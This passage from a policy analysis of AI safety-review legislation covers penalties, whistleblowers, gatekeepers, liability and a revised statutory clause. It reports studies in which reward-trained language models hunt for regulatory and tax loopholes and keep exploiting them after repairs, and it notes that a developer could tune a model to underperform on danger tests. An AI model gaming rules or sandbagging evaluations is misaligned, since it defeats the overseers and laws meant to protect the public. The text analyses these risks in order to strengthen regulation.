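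The discussion draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Few organisations might accept the work without that protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless auditor risks losing only its licence.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see a relabelled product or an unreported internal model long before a regulator does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found in 2010 that employees had brought 17% to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had. The share was 41% in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards matter.

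They also matter because employees take a large risk. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the discussion draft would give employees and contractors who suffered retaliation their jobs back, damages, legal costs and double back pay with interest. The office's summary of the draft does not mention a reward.

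The draft would protect people who report a violation of federal AI law. A lawful bypass isn't a violation, so an engineer who reported one might have no protection. California's SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but mainly when they come from staff who manage safety risks. A federal law could protect any employee who reports a reasonable belief that a model is dangerous or that the company structured a project to avoid review. This would lead to more mistaken reports and expose more trade secrets, so employees would need a confidential channel to officials who can handle such material.

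### Penalties that match the gain

Daily fines don't depend on how much a company earns by skipping a gate. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by launching 60 days early and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The discussion draft's maximum fine of $1 million a day would cost it $60 million if caught, or $12 million on average. The fine would have to reach $250 million, five times the gain, to remove the incentive.

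American federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain or the victims' loss, which in this example would average $20 million. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates what a polluter saved by delaying or avoiding compliance and tries to recover at least that much. This method could work for AI, although a company and a regulator would disagree about how many sales came from launching early. Very large fines may frighten careful companies away from products near the legal line, or bankrupt a small company over an honest mistake.

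Raising the chance of punishment may work better than raising the fine. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Neither approach deters an operator whose bypass is lawful, so penalties also need a purpose clause or a broad trigger that makes the bypass unlawful.

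### Gates held by somebody else

A legislature can also assign a gate to a company or agency that the operator depends on. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require an app store to ask developers whether their app generates such content and, if so, to check their labelling materials before listing the app. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

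The best evidence for this approach comes from online crime. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software that spam emails advertised. Sellers could replace a blocked website within hours, but replacing a bank was much harder. A follow-up study in 2012 found that complaints to the card networks could cut sellers off from payment.

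AI developers have more alternatives, since the largest own data centres and anyone can run a small open-weight model on their own computer. Cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft also develop models, so if they had to inspect customers' work, they could see what their competitors are building. An app store may reject harmless products out of caution, and the rejected developer usually has weaker rights of appeal than it would against a government agency.

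Public purchasers have a simpler option, which is to refuse to buy products that haven't passed the gate. American federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed a common security assessment, FedRAMP. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that 15 of 24 agencies didn't always follow the programme, and one used 90 services without FedRAMP authorisation. A purchaser that urgently needs a product has much the same reason as the seller to skip the gate.

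### Loophole search by AI systems

Looking for loopholes has usually required expensive lawyers. If language models can do it, the cost of bypassing the gate (R in the earlier inequality) falls for every operator. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked.

They built 72 simulated sets of rules. Thirty-two came from real regulations in which people had found loopholes that regulators later closed, and the researchers removed the later repairs. The other 40 were invented. The experiment then ran in a loop:

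- The model received the rules, its role and the way the simulation would score results, and wrote plans for getting a high score.
- A second model translated each plan into actions, simulated the consequences and calculated the score.
- The training rewarded plans that scored well and broke no rule.
- The system turned each successful exploit into a new rule forbidding it, and the model tried again.

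A judge model then compared the plans with the repairs that regulators had actually made. On the 32 historical sets, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that regulators had closed. Liu and colleagues compared 100 of the judge's decisions with human decisions and found that 93 matched.

One historical example came from American drug law. A brand-name manufacturer could delay approval of a generic competitor's product by 30 months if it sued the competitor for patent infringement, and could then obtain further delays by suing over more patents. The first rule this simulation produced limited the manufacturer to one delay, as Congress did in 2003. Later rules resembled reforms that Congress has considered but not passed.

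Without extra training, the same model found 53.75% of the loopholes when it wrote the same number of plans in one batch, so much of the ability behind the 61.25% figure was already there. The model may also have read about these loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. Its plan for cheap air travel used the established term "hidden city" ticketing. On the 20 sets of rules placed in fictional worlds, where memory would help less, the model scored 52.1% after training on those rules and 60.6% when it wrote one batch of plans without training. This weakens the claim that reward training makes a model better at finding new loopholes, although a model trained on the historical rules did do better on the invented ones.

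More troubling for legislators, the model kept finding loopholes after repairs in five 100-round simulations, often by adapting the same trick to the new wording. Multiplying the scoring penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many the model found. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes. A legislature that answers every exploit with another narrow prohibition can expect the same pattern, which is an argument for rules about function and purpose.

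None of this measures what happens in a real legal system, where regulators and judges can reject a plan. In a stricter test by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, tax experts gave two models from 2024 the legal texts, facts and goals behind 36 known tax strategies, and an expert graded the results. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's strategies, which appeared to be new, split the gains and losses of a paired investment between members of a fund so that the taxpayer received most of the loss and little of the gain.

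Models are less reliable at recognising a bad plan. When the researchers changed one step so that each strategy would certainly fail, three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 viable. An operator that trusted such advice could break the law while believing it had found a loophole. The models in both studies are well behind today's best, so the failure rates have probably fallen. Stronger models might also find more loopholes, Liu told the journal *Science*, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026).

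Operators may use these tools to exploit procedures as well as definitions. *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of opposing parties in court, warns that AI agents can use procedural gaps to impose costs and delays. If a review has a time limit, a developer could have a model write hundreds of plausible objections and supplementary documents in the last week.

### Testing a draft before it becomes law

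Governments can use the same search to audit regulations before adopting them, as Yulan He, one of Liu's co-authors, proposes. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) built a prototype that explores a formal, computer-readable version of a tax law, and they suggest that public bodies could test every new law this way. However, language models weren't good enough at translating the law into that form. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency in the American tax code unless an expert guided it.

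Estonia's parliament meant to lower the tax on all remote gambling, but the text for 2026 mentioned only games of skill, which freed online casinos from the tax. *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the cost at about €2 million a month. After the mistake became public, a former government official, Luukas Ilves, gave the law to Claude and Gemini, and both found the problem at once. He then built a tool that checks every pending bill. According to ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*, it looks for broken references, inconsistent terms and contradictions with the explanatory memorandum.

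Ilves already knew the law contained an error, which made the test easier than checking an unfamiliar bill. His tool also raises too many alarms. Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, citing WIRED, reports that it rated 102 of 112 bills as high risk, and Ilves calls some of the warnings pedantic. The timing of a check matters too. ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* gives a lawmaker's account in which a correction removed the faulty words in November but they reappeared in the version for the second reading, so a check of the corrected text in November would have found nothing wrong.

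A useful test of an AI safety law would use the final text, shortly before the vote. Several AI models would look for ways around the required review, and lawyers would check the most plausible plans. At nine hours a plan and $1,000 an hour, a common rate for American tax experts, checking 50 plans would cost $450,000. Congress could easily afford that, but a small state might not be able to. The legislature would have to repeat the test after enactment, because operators will search for loopholes with newer models and know things about their own products that no drafter knows.

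### A weak clause and its revision

Suppose a legislature starts with this clause:

> A developer with revenue above $500 million a year must submit a fully automated AI system to the Safety Office before its commercial release. If the Office has not decided within 30 days, the developer may release the system.

A revised version could read:

> (1) This section covers any AI system that reaches a danger level set by the Office, if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue or AI spending in the past year. (2) Until the Office clears the system, the developer may not publish its parameters, let outsiders use it under any name, or let it act on live systems, except that up to 50 safety testers under contract may use it. (3) Human review of the system's output does not exempt the system from this section. (4) The Office must decide within 30 days of receiving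 a complete file. If it does not, the developer may use the system internally and serve up to 500 identified customers from its own computers, but may not publish the parameters. (5) If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid this section, the Office may order a review as if the arrangement did not exist.

The table applies both versions to six cases, all involving a dangerous system.

| Case | Weak clause | Revised clause | What remains open |
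|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary with no revenue releases the group's model | Not covered | Covered | A start-up in which the group holds a large minority stake |
| An unreleased research agent edits the company's live code | Not covered | Covered | An agent that only suggests code |
| A developer publishes a model's weights free of charge | Arguable | No publication before clearance | A foreign developer beyond the Office's reach |
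| Millions of people use a free "preview" | Arguable | Covered | Nothing obvious |
| A clerk approves every output | Not covered | Covered | Nothing obvious |
| The Office is still reviewing on day 31 | Full release | Limited release | Customers that resell access |

The revision closes the preview and nominal-reviewer loopholes and narrows the other four. The purpose clause might cover the start-up if the large company had set it up to avoid review, but not if it was an ordinary investment. The research agent is harder to cover. If an engineer pastes in the agent's code without reading it, the agent has almost the same influence as one with direct access, yet the company can say that the engineer made the change. The 500-customer limit creates a new loophole, since one customer could be a company that resells the service to millions. Counting end users would close it but would require more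 record-keeping.

Neither version mentions updates, so a developer could get a less dangerous model approved and then improve it in small steps. Since the danger level depends on testing, a developer could also tune a model to do badly on the tests.

The revision delays lawful operators and raises their costs. Suppose a developer builds four systems in a year, uses all of them on live code and sells two. The revised clause requires four reviews instead of the weak clause's two, and they come earlier, before the company's own engineers can use the systems properly. If each file costs $200,000 to prepare (an invented figure), the yearly bill rises from $400,000 to $800,000. The Office's workload also doubles, so it will miss more deadlines unless it gets more staff. The developer also has to test every promising system against the danger level, including those that turn out to be harmless,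 and take legal advice on joint ventures that were not set up to avoid a review.

### Entrenchment, relocation and liability after harm

Large companies can spread such costs over more sales, so a broad gate may protect them from competitors. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. The websites dropped smaller suppliers more often, which raised market concentration by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The $500 million threshold in the revised clause directly spares small AI developers this burden, but it also leaves their dangerous models unreviewed.

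Moving abroad is a less effective way to avoid the gate when the gate depends on where customers are. A company can still withhold its product, as Apple did in 2024 when it delayed several AI features for iPhones in Europe and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Apple opposed that law and had an interest in making it look harmful, but its customers still had to wait. Moving research abroad is an easier way to avoid the gate, because the internal part of the revised clause would apply only where the legislature has jurisdiction over the developer. The Office could keep the clause up to date by changing the danger level without new legislation, but if officials were slow to do so, the clause would become as outdated as one with a fixed number.

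In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to the whole approach. She argues that AI companies want a new federal regulator because they could control it more easily than existing law. She accepts that expert agencies can help, but would rather strengthen liability for harm, with enforcement by state attorneys general and private lawsuits, so that capturing one agency wouldn't be enough to avoid enforcement. She argues that investors won't fund a product that carries a high risk of liability, and says lawsuits made cars and medicines safer.

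An operator that bypasses a safety gate may still be liable if its system hurts someone, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on training compute, a revenue threshold or whether a release is called a "preview". Liability also costs the makers of harmless products very little. But it may not deter risky development, since investors have kept funding AI companies whose own chief executives warn of catastrophe. Teachout would probably answer that this shows how weak liability has become.

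The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works less well than regulation when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue it successfully. In either case, the company has too little reason to prevent the harm. Both problems apply to the worst AI risks. Damage from an engineered disease could exceed any developer's assets, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Shavell also pointed out that regulators often know less about a product than its maker does, which favours liability for ordinary harms such as a misgraded exam. He concluded that liability and regulation often work best together.

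Senate negotiators were considering such a combination in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, which Teachout opposes. The negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

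A legislature could also tie liability more directly to safety review. If a system that had avoided review injured somebody, a court could presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to seek a review even where the law didn't clearly require one. This would burden small companies most, because they would have to pay for a voluntary review or risk defending a lawsuit without one.
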